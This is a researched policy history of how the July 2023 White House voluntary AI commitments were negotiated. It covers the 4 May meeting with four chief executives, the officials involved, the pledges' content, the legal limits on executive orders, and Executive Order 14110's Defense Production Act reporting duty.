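# How the July 2023 White House AI Commitments Were Negotiated and Drafted

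## The eight pledges and the officials and companies behind them

On 21 July 2023 the White House announced that seven American technology companies had accepted eight voluntary commitments on the safety, security and trustworthiness of artificial intelligence. The companies were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Vice President Kamala Harris and senior officials had met the chief executives of four of the seven at the White House on 4 May. In *Remarks by President Biden on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Biden said the companies would implement the commitments immediately. An executive order on AI followed on 30 October.

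The commitments are promises, not law. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies*, noted that the announcement contained no terms on enforcement or compliance. The firm did see one indirect route to enforcement, because the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, has in the past treated a company's failure to keep a public promise as deceptive. A company that ignored its pledges would therefore run some legal risk.

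### What the companies promised

The commitments themselves are in the White House's *Ensuring, Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), a short document that groups them under safety (pledges 1 and 2), security (3 and 4) and trust (5 to 8). In plain words, the companies promised to:

1. Red-team their models, with their own staff and with outside experts, for misuse, harm to society and dangers to national security.
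2. Work toward sharing information with one another and with governments about risks, dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards.
3. Protect unreleased model weights against hackers and against insiders.
4. Encourage outsiders to find and report flaws in their systems.
5. Develop ways for users to tell when audio or visual content comes from AI.
6. Report publicly on what their models can do, where they fall short and which uses suit them.
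7. Give priority to research on risks to society, including bias, discrimination and loss of privacy.
8. Build advanced AI that helps with major social problems, such as climate change and cancer.

Red-teaming, a practice that comes from security work, means testing a system by deliberately trying to make it fail or do harm. In the White House's *Background Press Call on New Artificial Intelligence Announcements* (2023), held the evening before the May meeting, a senior official told reporters that red-teaming had served cybersecurity well and that the government was adapting it for large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Under the first pledge, testers should examine whether a model can make it easier to build biological, chemical or radiological weapons, and whether it can help someone find and exploit holes in software. They should also examine what happens when a model uses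 other software tools or controls physical equipment, whether it can copy itself, and whether it discriminates.

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who copies them has the model. Under the third pledge, companies treat unreleased weights as core intellectual property, limit access to employees whose jobs require it, and run a programme to detect insiders who might leak or steal the weights. Companies can meet the fourth pledge with bug bounties, another cybersecurity practice, in which they pay outsiders to report weaknesses before anyone exploits them. Contests and prizes would also count.

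Watermarking puts a detectable signal into AI-made content so that people can check its origin, and provenance data records where a file came from. Companies may use either or both, and the mark has to identify the service or model that made the content but not the user who asked for it. The reports under the sixth pledge should cover the company's safety evaluations, the results of its adversarial tests and the model's effects on fairness and bias.

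A frontier model is one at or beyond the most capable level of its time. The term matters here because the pledges that mention particular models apply only to generative models (those that produce text, images or sound) more powerful than any already released. The companies intend to keep the pledges until regulations on substantially the same issues come into force.

### The seven companies

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft were among the largest companies in the world. Anthropic, Inflection and OpenAI were young firms that did little besides AI. OpenAI had made ChatGPT and GPT-4, and Microsoft was its main investor and partner. Former OpenAI employees had founded Anthropic, which made the Claude models. Google had the PaLM 2 model, Amazon had the Titan models, and Meta developed the Llama models. Inflection ran a chatbot named Pi.

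Four of the seven attended the May meeting, according to the White House readout (2023). *Remarks on Artificial Intelligence* (Office of the Federal Register, 2023) lists all seven company representatives for the July event.

| Company | 4 May 2023 | 21 July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | not present | Adam Selipsky, chief executive of Amazon Web Services |
| Anthropic | Dario Amodei, chief executive | Dario Amodei |
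| Google | Sundar Pichai, chief executive | Kent Walker, president of global affairs |
| Inflection | not present | Mustafa Suleyman, chief executive and cofounder |
| Meta | not present | Nick Clegg, president of global affairs |
| Microsoft | Satya Nadella, chairman and chief executive | Brad Smith, vice chair and president |
| OpenAI | Sam Altman, chief executive | Greg Brockman, president and cofounder |

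Amodei was the only one of the four chief executives to come back for the announcement. The other three companies sent another senior executive.

In September 2023, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and White House chief of staff Jeff Zients brought in eight more companies (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). Apple joined in July 2024, bringing the total to sixteen by the White House's count.

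### The officials

Several White House offices dealt with AI in 2023, and their duties overlapped. Public information about how they divided the work comes partly from official statements and partly from officials who spoke to reporters anonymously.

The Office of the Chief of Staff, led by Zients since February 2023, ran the effort. Jeremy Diamond, in *From ChatGPT to executive orders*, reported for CNN on 20 June that the office was steering the AI work and that senior officials had been meeting two to three times a week since earlier that spring. Several people familiar with the work credited Zients with the faster pace. The office's leading role is also on the record, since the White House gave the same meeting frequency in a statement that day, which the trade publication MeriTalk quoted, and an official told The Hill that Zients was overseeing the process, according to the press round-up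 in the White House's *President Biden Convenes Leading AI Experts and Researchers* (2023).

Bruce Reed, Zients's deputy for policy, oversaw national AI policy in that role, according to his contributor page at Tech Policy Press, *Bruce Reed*. On the day of the announcement, he and Zients both told Axios that the government would have to go further (*Zients says Biden will push for more AI authority*, 2023).

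Ben Buchanan became special advisor for AI in June 2023, when work on the commitments was already under way. He had been a professor at Georgetown University, working on cybersecurity and AI, and then director for technology and national security at the National Security Council. In CSIS's *International AI Policy* (2024), the transcript of an event at the Washington research institute, the host said Buchanan worked in the Office of the Chief of Staff. In Washington AI Network's *Exclusive Interview* (2024), Buchanan recalled that Biden and Harris brought in the chief executives in May to discuss the need for voluntary commitments, that officials then worked on them with the companies, and that the companies came back in July. His account is first-hand, but he has a stake in how the commitments are seen.

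The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) advises the president on science and technology and has no power to regulate companies. Its director, Arati Prabhakar, was also Biden's science adviser and one of the people he turned to with questions about AI, according to Fortune's *White House science adviser says new safeguards against A.I. risks* (2023). Axios' *Biden races to come up with AI plan* (2023) quoted the invitation Prabhakar sent for the May meeting.

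At the National Security Council, Anne Neuberger was the deputy national security adviser for cyber and emerging technology. In late April, she met executives from companies including OpenAI and Microsoft in San Francisco, on the sidelines of the RSA cybersecurity conference. FedScoop's *White House cyber adviser raises AI watermarking in private meeting* bases its account of the conversation on one unnamed senior official, who said that industry leaders had invited Neuberger and that she urged them to consider watermarking and to share what they learned about safety. Her superior, the national security adviser Jake Sullivan, attended the May meeting. By June, Diamond reported, Sullivan and his team were developing policies on the cybersecurity risks of AI and working on international norms with the G7.

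Raimondo led the Commerce Department rather than a White House office. The department includes the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards and guidance. She also attended the May meeting, as did Lael Brainard and Susan Rice, the heads of the president's economic and domestic policy staffs, and Stuart Delery, the White House counsel. The participant list does not make clear whether they had any part in the July text.

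### Law and guidance in spring 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and the more capable GPT-4 in March 2023. Diamond reported that in early April, Biden watched an aide in the Oval Office use ChatGPT to turn a Supreme Court ruling on a dispute between New Jersey and Delaware into a Bruce Springsteen song. The meeting also covered cybersecurity and jobs, and by the end Biden had reminded his staff that AI should be a top priority. People who had advised the White House on AI told Diamond that before then, they had worried the administration was paying too little attention to the subject.

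Congress had passed no statute governing how companies develop or release such models. Axios counted "almost no AI-specific regulations" in the United States at the time of the May meeting, while the European Union was well on the way to a wide-ranging AI act. Older laws did apply. A landlord or employer who discriminates with the help of software still breaks the law, and in late April four federal enforcement agencies had restated that they would use their existing powers against harms from AI. Power over the models themselves was another matter. Even in June 2024 Buchanan told the Washington AI Network that the government could not compel companies to disclose to the public what material they had trained their systems on, and that it had no authority to require more secure AI systems. (The administration's reasons for taking a voluntary route come later.)

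Officials did have two texts of their own to build on, neither of them binding on companies.

The older is the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, which the White House published in October 2022, before ChatGPT came out. At the CSIS event, Buchanan credited Alondra Nelson and her team at OSTP with leading the work. The 73-page document sets out five principles for automated systems that affect people's lives. The systems should be safe and effective, should not discriminate, and should protect personal data. People should know when a system is in use and how it reaches its results, and should be able to turn to a human instead. Despite its name, the document creates no rights enforceable in court.

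NIST published the other, the *AI Risk Management Framework*, on 26 January 2023. *Summer of AI Action*, a timeline of federal measures from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, describes it as a joint product of the public and private sectors. It is a manual for organisations that build or use AI and sorts their work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. An organisation first settles who is responsible for risk, then works out where a system could do harm, measures that harm as well as it can and decides what to do about it. The framework is voluntary, as the privacy group EPIC noted in *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023).

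The readout of the May meeting cites both texts as standards for responsible conduct by the companies. The July commitments name only the NIST framework, as an example of the shared standards companies might adopt under the second pledge.

Biden had also signed an executive order in February 2023 that directed federal agencies to root out bias in their use of new technologies, including AI. Executive orders generally direct agencies, and a president can use one to bind private firms only where an existing law gives him the power.

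### The main dates

The public first heard of the commitments before July. Bloomberg Law's *AI Firms Plan New Privacy Commitments Soon, White House Says* (2023) reported on 9 June that Zients had said on the podcast Pod Save America that officials and companies were working on them "right now".

| Date (2023) | Event |
|---|---|
| Late April | Neuberger meets technology executives in San Francisco and raises watermarking, according to an unnamed official who spoke to FedScoop. |
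| 4 May | Harris and senior officials meet the chief executives of Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI; Biden drops by. |
| 20 June | Biden meets eight outside experts in San Francisco. The White House confirms that officials are working to secure commitments from AI companies, and an unnamed official tells Diamond to expect them by July. |
| 21 July | Biden announces the eight commitments with representatives of the seven companies. |
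| 30 October | Biden issues Executive Order 14110 on AI. |

The White House later described Executive Order 14110 as building on the commitments. Buchanan stressed that the order went further by requiring companies to give the government detailed results of their safety tests, where the commitments had asked only for public reports. The requirement relied on the Defense Production Act, which gives the president emergency powers over industry. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, on his first day back in office.

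## The White House meeting with four chief executives on 4 May 2023

The administration had asked AI companies for voluntary measures before Harris met the four chief executives. Neuberger asked for them in late April, when she met executives from OpenAI, Microsoft and other firms during the RSA conference.

### Neuberger's requests in San Francisco

The unnamed official who described the conversation to FedScoop said the companies were asked whether they would consider watermarking their models' output, being more open about their training data, and sharing more about their work on trust and safety, the industry's term for preventing abuse of a service. Watermarks were meant to counter disinformation made with AI. The argument for openness about data was that a model trained on bad material will produce bad material, and the official gave the message board 4chan as an example. The official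 also hoped that companies would stop competing on safety and share what they learned with one another.

Watermarking was easier to grant than openness about training data. It already had supporters in government and industry, and Lynne Parker, formerly the White House's top AI official, publicly proposed it around the same time. O'Brien and Boak (2023), in *Vice President Kamala Harris is meeting with the chiefs of Google*, reported for the Associated Press that OpenAI and some other companies had been secretive about their training data. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI firm Hugging Face, told them that a company worried about liability for something in its data may have little incentive to track that data carefully. She doubted that OpenAI could describe all of its data in enough detail to help with concerns about consent, privacy and licensing.

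Meanwhile, negotiators had added a provision to the EU's draft AI act that would require developers of systems like ChatGPT to disclose the copyrighted material they trained on. Neuberger was asking for something similar, but voluntary. Watermarking later became part of the fifth of the eight pledges, none of which covers disclosure of training data.

The official had an interest in showing that the administration was pressing the industry. Microsoft declined to comment on the meeting, and OpenAI did not respond. The official also said that the White House often arranged for AI companies to meet government experts. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2023), issued on the morning of 4 May, gives this some support. In it, the administration said it was enlisting cybersecurity experts from across the national security agencies to make sure leading AI companies had access to best practices, including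 ways to protect their models and networks.

### The invitation and the evening before

Prabhakar's invitation to the chief executives had reached the press by 2 May. According to Axios' *Top AI CEOs will meet at White House* (2023), she wrote that officials wanted "a frank discussion" of the risks each side saw in current and near-term AI development, how to reduce those risks, and how else they could work together so that Americans would benefit from AI without being harmed by it.

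The Reuters report *Google, Microsoft CEOs called to AI meeting at White House* (Bose and Shepardson, 2023) quoted a firmer passage about the president's "expectation" that companies make sure their products are safe before offering them to the public. The executives therefore knew Biden's position and knew that officials wanted to hear their view of the risks. Neither quoted passage proposes a set of written commitments.

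Officials did not mention such a set either when they briefed reporters on the evening of 3 May. One reporter asked whether the meeting would cover regulation and whether it was a precursor to a push for new laws. An official replied that the United States did not see itself in a race with the EU, and that Biden wanted Congress to act on a bipartisan basis to hold technology companies accountable. Another reporter asked whether the administration trusted these companies, given the history of social media. The official did not say yes or no. She said that many of the companies had spoken about their responsibilities and that officials wanted a conversation about "how they're going to fulfill those pledges", according to the White House transcript. She seems to have meant statements the companies had already made on their own. The only new promise from industry that officials announced on the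 call was to take part in a public test of the companies' models in August.

### Two hours in the Roosevelt Room

The meeting took place in the Roosevelt Room in the West Wing. It began at 11:45 a.m. and lasted two hours, according to Reuters' *Biden meets Microsoft, Google CEOs on AI dangers* (2023). Altman, Amodei, Nadella and Pichai represented the companies. Harris led a group of ten from the government. The others were Raimondo, Prabhakar, Zients, Reed, Sullivan, Rice, Brainard, Delery and Mike Donilon, a senior adviser to Biden. Of the ten, only Donilon was missing from the list Axios had published two days earlier. Neuberger did not attend, according to the official list, although she had been talking to two of the four companies about a week earlier.

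Everyone listed as present was a chief executive, a cabinet member or a senior White House figure. Such people set a direction and leave the drafting to their staff, so it would be surprising if they had gone through wording that day. Nobody outside can check, because the White House closed the meeting to the press. Even the pool reporter, who covers the president's day for other journalists, had only an official notice to pass on. Kane (2023) sent it out at 12:57 p.m. in *Pool Reports of May 4, 2023*, reporting that Biden had dropped by and listing those present.

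The fullest account is therefore the White House readout, the summary that officials released after the meeting. It gives three topics of discussion:

- **Transparency.** Companies needed to be more open about their AI systems with policymakers, the public and others.
- **Evaluation.** It was important to be able to "evaluate, verify, and validate" the safety, security and efficacy of the systems. In engineering, to verify a product is to check that it meets its specification, and to validate it is to check that it does what its users need. Both are hard with a chatbot, which has no complete specification and which people use for almost anything.
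- **Security.** Companies needed to protect their systems from malicious actors and attacks.

The first of these includes what Neuberger had asked for on training data, and the third was a natural concern for a security conference. Evaluation was newer, at least in public, and the administration paired it with that morning's announcement of the August test.

The readout also covers risks to safety, security, human and civil rights, privacy, jobs and democratic values. The evening before, an official had given reporters examples: self-driving vehicles, cyberattacks, biased decisions about housing or employment, real-time surveillance, deepfakes and job losses from automation. Existing systems could already cause most of these harms. Neither list includes biological weapons, which the first pledge would name in July, though the fact sheet mentions biosecurity among the national security concerns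 officials were working on.

In *Statement by the Vice President After Meeting with CEOs*, Harris (2023) wrote that she had told the executives that the private sector has an "ethical, moral, and legal responsibility" to ensure that its products are safe and secure. The word "legal" went further than the readout, which described the responsibility only as "fundamental". Harris added that every company must comply with existing laws to protect the American people, so by "legal" she may have meant only the consumer protection and civil rights law that already applied.

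Harris also said publicly that she and Biden were committed to "advancing potential new regulations and supporting new legislation". This was the closest thing to a warning to the companies in that day's official record, though she did not specify a bill, an agency or a date.

Biden stopped by briefly and told the executives that their work had "enormous potential and enormous danger", according to Euronews (2023), which quoted a video on his Twitter account. MeriTalk reported that he also said he knew they understood this, and that he hoped they could "educate us" about what was most needed to protect society and advance the technology. According to the White House readout, he came to stress that companies must make sure their products are safe and secure before release.

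Both versions of the short speech can be true, and both attitudes also appeared in the invitation. But they suggest different relations between government and industry. A president who states an expectation sets a standard, even if he cannot enforce it, whereas asking companies what protections are needed lets them help decide the standard.

### What the executives agreed to

The executives said little as they left. Asked whether the companies agreed on regulation, Altman told reporters that "we're surprisingly on the same page on what needs to happen", Reuters reported. Given the question, "we" more naturally refers to the companies than to the companies and the White House together. Altman did not tell reporters what the companies thought needed to happen.

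Pichai answered "yes" when asked whether the meeting had been productive, and Nadella ignored questions, according to Fox News' *Tech companies silent on details of AI meeting with Biden*. Fox News then asked all four companies detailed questions. Google did not reply, Microsoft said it had "nothing to share" and OpenAI declined. Anthropic sent one sentence, saying it was honoured to have met Harris and looked forward to continuing the conversation about safer and more trustworthy systems. No company disputed the White House's account or confirmed it in any detail.

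The executives' only promise in the White House readout was to "continue engaging with the Administration" so that Americans could benefit from AI. The two sides also agreed that more work was needed on safeguards. Officials had called on the executives to act in line with the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* and the NIST framework, but the readout does not record anyone agreeing to do so.

Politico Magazine reported that officials asked the companies to come back in a month with ideas for rules, a request that does not appear in the readout or in Harris's statement. If so, the government invited the first proposals from the firms the rules would cover, which is relevant to the later argument about who wrote the commitments.

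Some evidence supports the report that officials asked the executives for rules within a month. Harris ended her statement by saying that she looked forward to "the follow through and follow up in the weeks to come", which fits a request with a short deadline, though it would also fit an ordinary promise of further meetings. Biden had explicitly asked the executives what they thought was most needed. The timing also fits, since a one-month deadline would have fallen in early June, and by 9 June Zients had said publicly that work on the commitments was under way. This evidence does not confirm the deadline or show that officials asked for rules in particular, but it makes the report plausible, and nothing in the official record contradicts it.

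The meeting established that the talks would continue and set three subjects for them. It also made clear to the chief executives that the president was paying attention, which may have mattered more inside the companies than anything in the readout.

Harris had spoken of regulation and legislation, so it was still publicly undecided whether the outcome would be a law, an agency rule or a set of voluntary promises. The readout contains no text, timetable or way to check what a company did afterwards. It was also unclear whether safeguards would apply to products already on the market. Biden and his officials repeatedly spoke of safety before release, but millions of people were already using ChatGPT. In July, the companies limited the pledges about particular models to future, more powerful ones.

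### The measures announced that morning

The administration had three announcements ready for 4 May, and it released them before the executives arrived. None depended on the meeting.

One was $140 million from the National Science Foundation, the federal agency that funds much of the country's academic science, for seven new National AI Research Institutes. The institutes bring together universities, federal agencies and companies, and the new ones would work on subjects such as climate, agriculture, energy, public health, education and cybersecurity. They would bring the total to 25 institutes, with about half a billion dollars in combined funding, an official said on the White House press call.

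The Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies' spending and programmes, would also publish a draft policy that summer on how agencies develop, buy and use AI, and would invite public comment. The president had real authority here because agencies have to follow such guidance. It could also affect the companies indirectly. Mollman (2023), in *The White House on why Mark Zuckerberg wasn't invited*, pointed out for Fortune that federal purchasing rules could influence the market for AI products.

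Under the remaining measure, Anthropic, Google, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and Stability AI had agreed to let people attack their models at DEF CON, a large hacker convention held in Las Vegas each August. Scale AI, which prepares training data and tests models, would supply the platform. According to the White House fact sheet, thousands of participants would examine how closely the models followed the *Blueprint* and the NIST framework. The organisers would follow responsible disclosure, under which a tester reports a flaw to the company and gives it time to fix the problem before it becomes widely known.

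This was a voluntary commitment by AI companies, built around red-teaming and announced by the White House eleven weeks before the July pledges. In some ways it was more concrete than those pledges, since it had a date, a place and outside testers whom the companies had not individually chosen. It was also much narrower. On the press call, a reporter asked whether the test would continue as companies released new products or was "just kind of a one-shot snapshot". The official called it an important first step and did not say what would follow. Heather Frase, a senior fellow at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told O'Brien and Boak that the event would let very skilled and creative people test the models "in one kind of big burst", but cautioned that it might be less thorough than a prolonged audit. A test in August could not cover a model finished in October, and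 the first July pledge addresses that gap by applying red-teaming to new models.

### Meta's absence and the missing critics

Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, was the most conspicuous absentee. Mollman reported that an administration official had told CNN the meeting was for "companies currently leading in the space", especially those with consumer products. Meta did not immediately reply to Mollman's request for comment.

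Meta had been trying hard to present itself as a leader in AI. A week earlier, Zuckerberg had said "AI" more than 20 times in his opening remarks on an earnings call, and in April he had called AI the company's single largest investment. But Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, had told Nikkei Asia that the company would commercialise its generative AI by December. Reuters had also obtained an internal memo from the previous September in which Meta executives discussed how a late move to AI-friendly hardware had slowed the company.

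The official's explanation fits Meta fairly well. It fits Anthropic less well, since Fox News described the company that week as a start-up working on its own chatbot. Officials may have thought more about who was building the most capable models than about who had the most users, though nobody said so on the record. Microsoft backed OpenAI and Google backed Anthropic, as O'Brien and Boak noted, so the four companies at the meeting were in effect two partnerships. By July, Meta, Amazon and Inflection had joined the original four.

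Other critics objected to the absence of people from outside the industry. Tech Newsday's *Biden's meeting with AI firms displeases ethics experts* (2023), published on 8 May, reported complaints from AI ethics specialists that the White House had left out researchers who had been warning about the technology for years. They also said that several of the invited companies had poor records on ethics. On the same day, 16 experts in digital justice and human rights, many of them from the Global South, published a letter with a related complaint. Free Press' *Digital-Justice and Human-Rights Experts from Across the Globe Raise Concerns* (2023) quoted their view that "tech CEOs and their public relations departments" had for too long defined media coverage of the risks. The letter mainly criticized the news media, but the experts also called on policymakers to seek guidance from the communities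 that AI harms most.

The complaint is partly justified. Developers know things about their systems that outsiders cannot, and a voluntary agreement needs the consent of those who will carry it out. But these are poor reasons to leave everyone else out of a discussion of what protections society needs. A developer has an interest in rules it can meet cheaply, and it may give less weight to harms to people who are not its customers, such as a rental applicant rejected by a biased program.

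The White House replied that the meeting was one of many. On the eve of the meeting, officials said they were in constant contact with nonprofits and academic experts as well as companies, and the readout describes a broader effort that included advocates and civil rights organisations. Later meetings partly support this. Diamond reported that Biden met outside experts in San Francisco on 20 June to get a view from beyond the industry. In the second week of July, Harris brought together leaders of consumer protection, labour and civil rights groups, along with Prabhakar and Neera Tanden, by then the domestic policy adviser. Harris told them that the choice between innovation and protecting the public was a false one, according to the White House's *Readout of Vice President Harris's Meeting* (2023).

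Even so, the order of these meetings favoured the companies. Harris met the consumer, labour and civil rights leaders just over a week before the announcement, after officials and companies had been working on the commitments for at least a month.

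## Why the administration wanted quick voluntary pledges before an executive order

Officials were working on the pledges by early June 2023, but most of their explanations for choosing voluntary pledges came later, in speeches, fact sheets and interviews between 21 July and 30 October. By then they were defending a finished policy and had an interest in making it look deliberate. Still, their explanations are consistent with one another, and several can be checked against later events.

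### The reasons officials gave

The simplest reason was that companies could start keeping voluntary pledges on the day they made them. The White House's fact sheet for the July announcement, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), describes the companies as undertaking the pledges "immediately" while the administration prepares an executive order and pursues bipartisan legislation. O'Brien and Miller (2023), in *White House sets AI safeguard agreements*, reported for the Associated Press that the administration meant the pledges to address risks at once, ahead of a longer effort to pass laws in Congress.

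In July, the White House called the pledges "a critical step". Nearly two months later, when eight more companies joined, it called them "an important bridge to government action". The thinking was much the same, since the July fact sheet already mentioned the coming executive order. But several advocacy groups had asked for enforceable rules in the meantime, and the new wording may have been partly a response to them.

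On 21 July, Biden said social media had shown what harm a powerful technology can do without the right safeguards, according to the White House transcript. Boak and O'Brien (2023), in *Biden signing new AI order*, reported that Biden believed the government had been late to deal with social media and that young Americans were now struggling with related mental health problems. This is a good argument for acting early but a weaker one for relying on voluntary pledges, because several critics concluded from the same history that technology companies do not keep their promises.

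Officials also said that the president had demanded speed. Zients recalled Biden telling his staff, "We can't move at a normal government pace", and that they had to move at least as fast as the technology. Zients's deputy, Reed, described Biden as "impressed and alarmed" after seeing fake images of himself and hearing how software can clone a voice from three seconds of recording. Both men spoke to Boak and O'Brien as Biden prepared to sign the order, when the White House wanted to look quick. But Prabhakar had given a similar account in August. Fortune reported that when an interviewer asked her for a timeline of further measures, she would only say "fast", and added that this came "directly from the top". Her account and the June reports of senior officials meeting several times a week make the urgency credible, though nobody outside can check Biden's exact words.

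Zients also cited the changing technology as a reason. "It's a moving target," he told Bloomberg Government on the day of the announcement (*Biden Vows to Stay ‘Vigilant’ on AI as Firms Unveil Safeguards*, 2023), and officials would have to work out "the next round of commitments as the technologies change". Officials and companies can revise voluntary pledges whenever they agree to, whereas Congress may take years to amend a law.

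Zients and other officials said they would struggle to keep pace unless Congress passed stricter rules and gave regulators dedicated funding. In an NPR interview published in Michigan Public's *The White House and big tech companies release commitments on managing AI*, he called the pledges a good start but "just a start". He said the government would use "every lever" it had to enforce them, although NPR found no exact plan for doing so.

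Prabhakar said in an interview that promises would fall short even if every company meant them, because the market limits how far any one company can go. A firm that delays a product for extra tests may lose customers to a rival that does not. She also compared AI with medicines. Doctors cannot predict exactly how a drug will act in a patient's body, but they can use it safely because clinical trials show that it is safe enough. The comparison supports legislation more than pledges, because the law requires drug companies to run those trials.

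### What a president can order

Limits on the president's legal power help explain why officials sought voluntary pledges. Richards (2021) explained in *Executive Orders*, written for the Congressional Research Service, that the Constitution does not mention executive orders and no statute gives presidents a general power to issue them. An order has the force of law only if it rests on the president's constitutional powers or on a power that Congress has delegated to him.

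The president heads the executive branch, so he can easily direct federal agencies by executive order. He can tell them how to use their existing powers, what to buy and what to study, but he cannot give them powers that Congress has not granted. Most of Executive Order 14110 consisted of such instructions. Harris and Jaikaran (2024), in *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress*, counted more than 100 specific actions for over 50 federal bodies.

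To make a private developer such as OpenAI or Meta test a model, the president needs a statute that covers the matter, and a company that doubts his authority can go to court. Judges then apply a test from *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the 1952 case in which the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War. Under that test, the president's power is strongest when he acts with authority from Congress, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when he acts against its will. Congress had been silent on the testing and release of AI models.

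Executive orders also take time to prepare. An official writes a draft, and the Office of Management and Budget circulates it to the agencies concerned. Richards noted that this commonly takes at least three drafts and three rounds of comments. Justice Department lawyers then review the text before it goes to the president for signature. A voluntary pledge legally requires none of these steps. Officials only need the companies to agree, which is probably a large part of why the pledges came first.

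### The Defense Production Act

Biden's lawyers found authority in the Defense Production Act for the part of the order that did bind private firms. Congress passed the act in 1950, after the Korean War began. *Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026) describes its three main parts. Title I lets the president make companies accept and prioritise contracts that national defence requires. Title III lets him encourage production of critical goods with loans and grants. Title VII includes a power to gather information from companies, which is the power Biden used, according to an analysis in Lawfare.

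Morrison Foerster's *The AI Executive Order* (2023), a law firm's guide for clients, sets out the resulting duty. The order told the Commerce Secretary to require reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models", meaning large models with many uses that could seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. The reports had to cover:

- plans for training the model, and how the company protects that training against sophisticated threats;
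- who owns and holds the model weights, and how the company protects them;
- the results of red-teaming, and any other safety measures.

Until the secretary set other criteria, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences. Training OpenAI's GPT-3 had taken about 3.14 × 10²³ operations, roughly 1/318 of the general threshold. Owners of computing clusters capable of at least 10²⁰ operations per second, equivalent to around 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, had to report the clusters' location and total computing power.

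The order borrowed from the pledges, or at least drew on the same concerns. Until NIST wrote its testing guidance, the order required companies to report any red-teaming on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, a model's use of tools to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. The first July pledge covers all of these, as well as discrimination, which is missing from the order's interim list. One likely reason is that a defence statute applies more easily to weapons than to bias, though this is an inference from comparing the two texts.

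Even this limited duty had an uncertain legal basis. A week after Biden signed the order, Morrison Foerster treated as unresolved whether the act allowed the government to compel such disclosures. Ball and Frazier, writing about a later proposal for mandatory vetting of models, argued that officials more commonly use the information-gathering power to find weak points in supply chains. In their view, forcing a company to disclose a model to the government does not clearly fall under any part of the act.

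A company could report a disturbing test result and then release the model anyway. The administration needed Congress to make release depend on passing a test, or to create a licence and a regulator with money to enforce it. Microsoft's Smith said on the day of the announcement that his company supported a licensing regime for the most powerful models, but Biden could not create one by executive order. A statute would also have been harder to undo, because a later president can revoke an executive order alone, as Trump did with Biden's.

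The Trump administration eventually took a voluntary approach too. Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) describes a June 2026 order under which developers may give the government up to 30 days' access to a powerful model before other trusted partners receive it. The order explicitly states that it creates no mandatory licensing. Two very different administrations chose voluntary frameworks, which suggests that the legal limits were real, although a president who disliked regulation might have preferred such a framework anyway.

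### The privacy bill that stalled in 2022

Officials who said they needed Congress had recently watched it fail to pass a privacy law, an easier subject. In July 2022 the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved the American Data Privacy and Protection Act by 53 to 2. On 1 September House Speaker Nancy Pelosi announced that she did not support the bill in its current form, according to Axios' *Pelosi rejects bipartisan privacy bill* (2022). California's governor and others had told Pelosi, who represented the state, that the bill did not guarantee the same protections as California's own privacy law.

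The dispute was about pre-emption, the rule that a federal law can override state laws on the same subject. Brookings' *Will California be the death of national privacy legislation?* argued that Californians were defending a law weaker than the federal bill. It cited three advocacy groups that had compared the two on 25 points and judged the federal bill stronger on 14 and California's law stronger on two. The bill also lacked the support of Maria Cantwell, the chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, who wanted further changes. The full House never voted on it.

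Parts of the bill dealt with AI directly. It would have required organisations that used algorithms in important decisions about people to evaluate them to reduce the risk of discrimination, and those holding the most data to record detailed impact assessments. People could have sued over some violations. If Congress had passed the bill that autumn, regulators would have had statutory authority over some AI systems around the time ChatGPT came out. The bill would not have covered most of what is in the July pledges, such as testing for dangerous capabilities or preventing the theft of model weights.

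CSIS, a research institute, wrote in *The Biden Administration’s Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence* that Congress's inability to agree on legislation had made the administration rely on its executive powers. CSIS was making a general point, but the privacy bill is a good example. Biden was still asking Congress for strict limits on the collection of personal data when he announced the AI commitments, ten months after Pelosi's statement.

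Officials probably wanted pledges before an order because an order takes time and has limited power over private firms. The bill's failure explains only why they would not wait for a statute, since Congress had no part in either the pledges or the order.

### Foreign governments and the unfinished EU law

The administration also had foreign governments in mind. According to the July fact sheet, officials had consulted 20 of them about the commitments. These were the six other members of the G7 group of large democratic economies (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan and the United Kingdom), along with Australia, Brazil, Chile, India, Israel, Kenya, Mexico, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Nigeria, the Philippines, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. The list does not include China or the European Union as an institution, although it includes four EU members.

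Neither the July nor the September fact sheet includes any government's comments or identifies a change that resulted from them. In September, the White House wrote that it had consulted these governments "in developing these commitments", which implies some influence on the text. In July, it had written only that it consulted them "on" the commitments. Officials may have asked allies for advice or simply told them what was coming.

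The week after the announcement, Secretary of State Antony Blinken and Raimondo wrote in an opinion piece, *To shape the future of AI, we must act quickly*, that the United States would work through the G7's Hiroshima Process, a set of talks on AI led by Japan, to "expand and internationalise these commitments". They hoped the talks could inform an international code of conduct for companies and governments. They also promised to align American policy with Europe's through the US-EU Trade and Technology Council.

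The United States wanted to lead such talks but had no AI law to offer as a model. The pledges gave its diplomats a short text to propose, one that the leading developers had already accepted. Blinken and Raimondo did not say this directly, but they argued that the country had the "ability and responsibility" to lead because so many of those developers were American. Meta's Clegg was more explicit, calling the pledges "a model for other governments to follow", Bloomberg Government reported.

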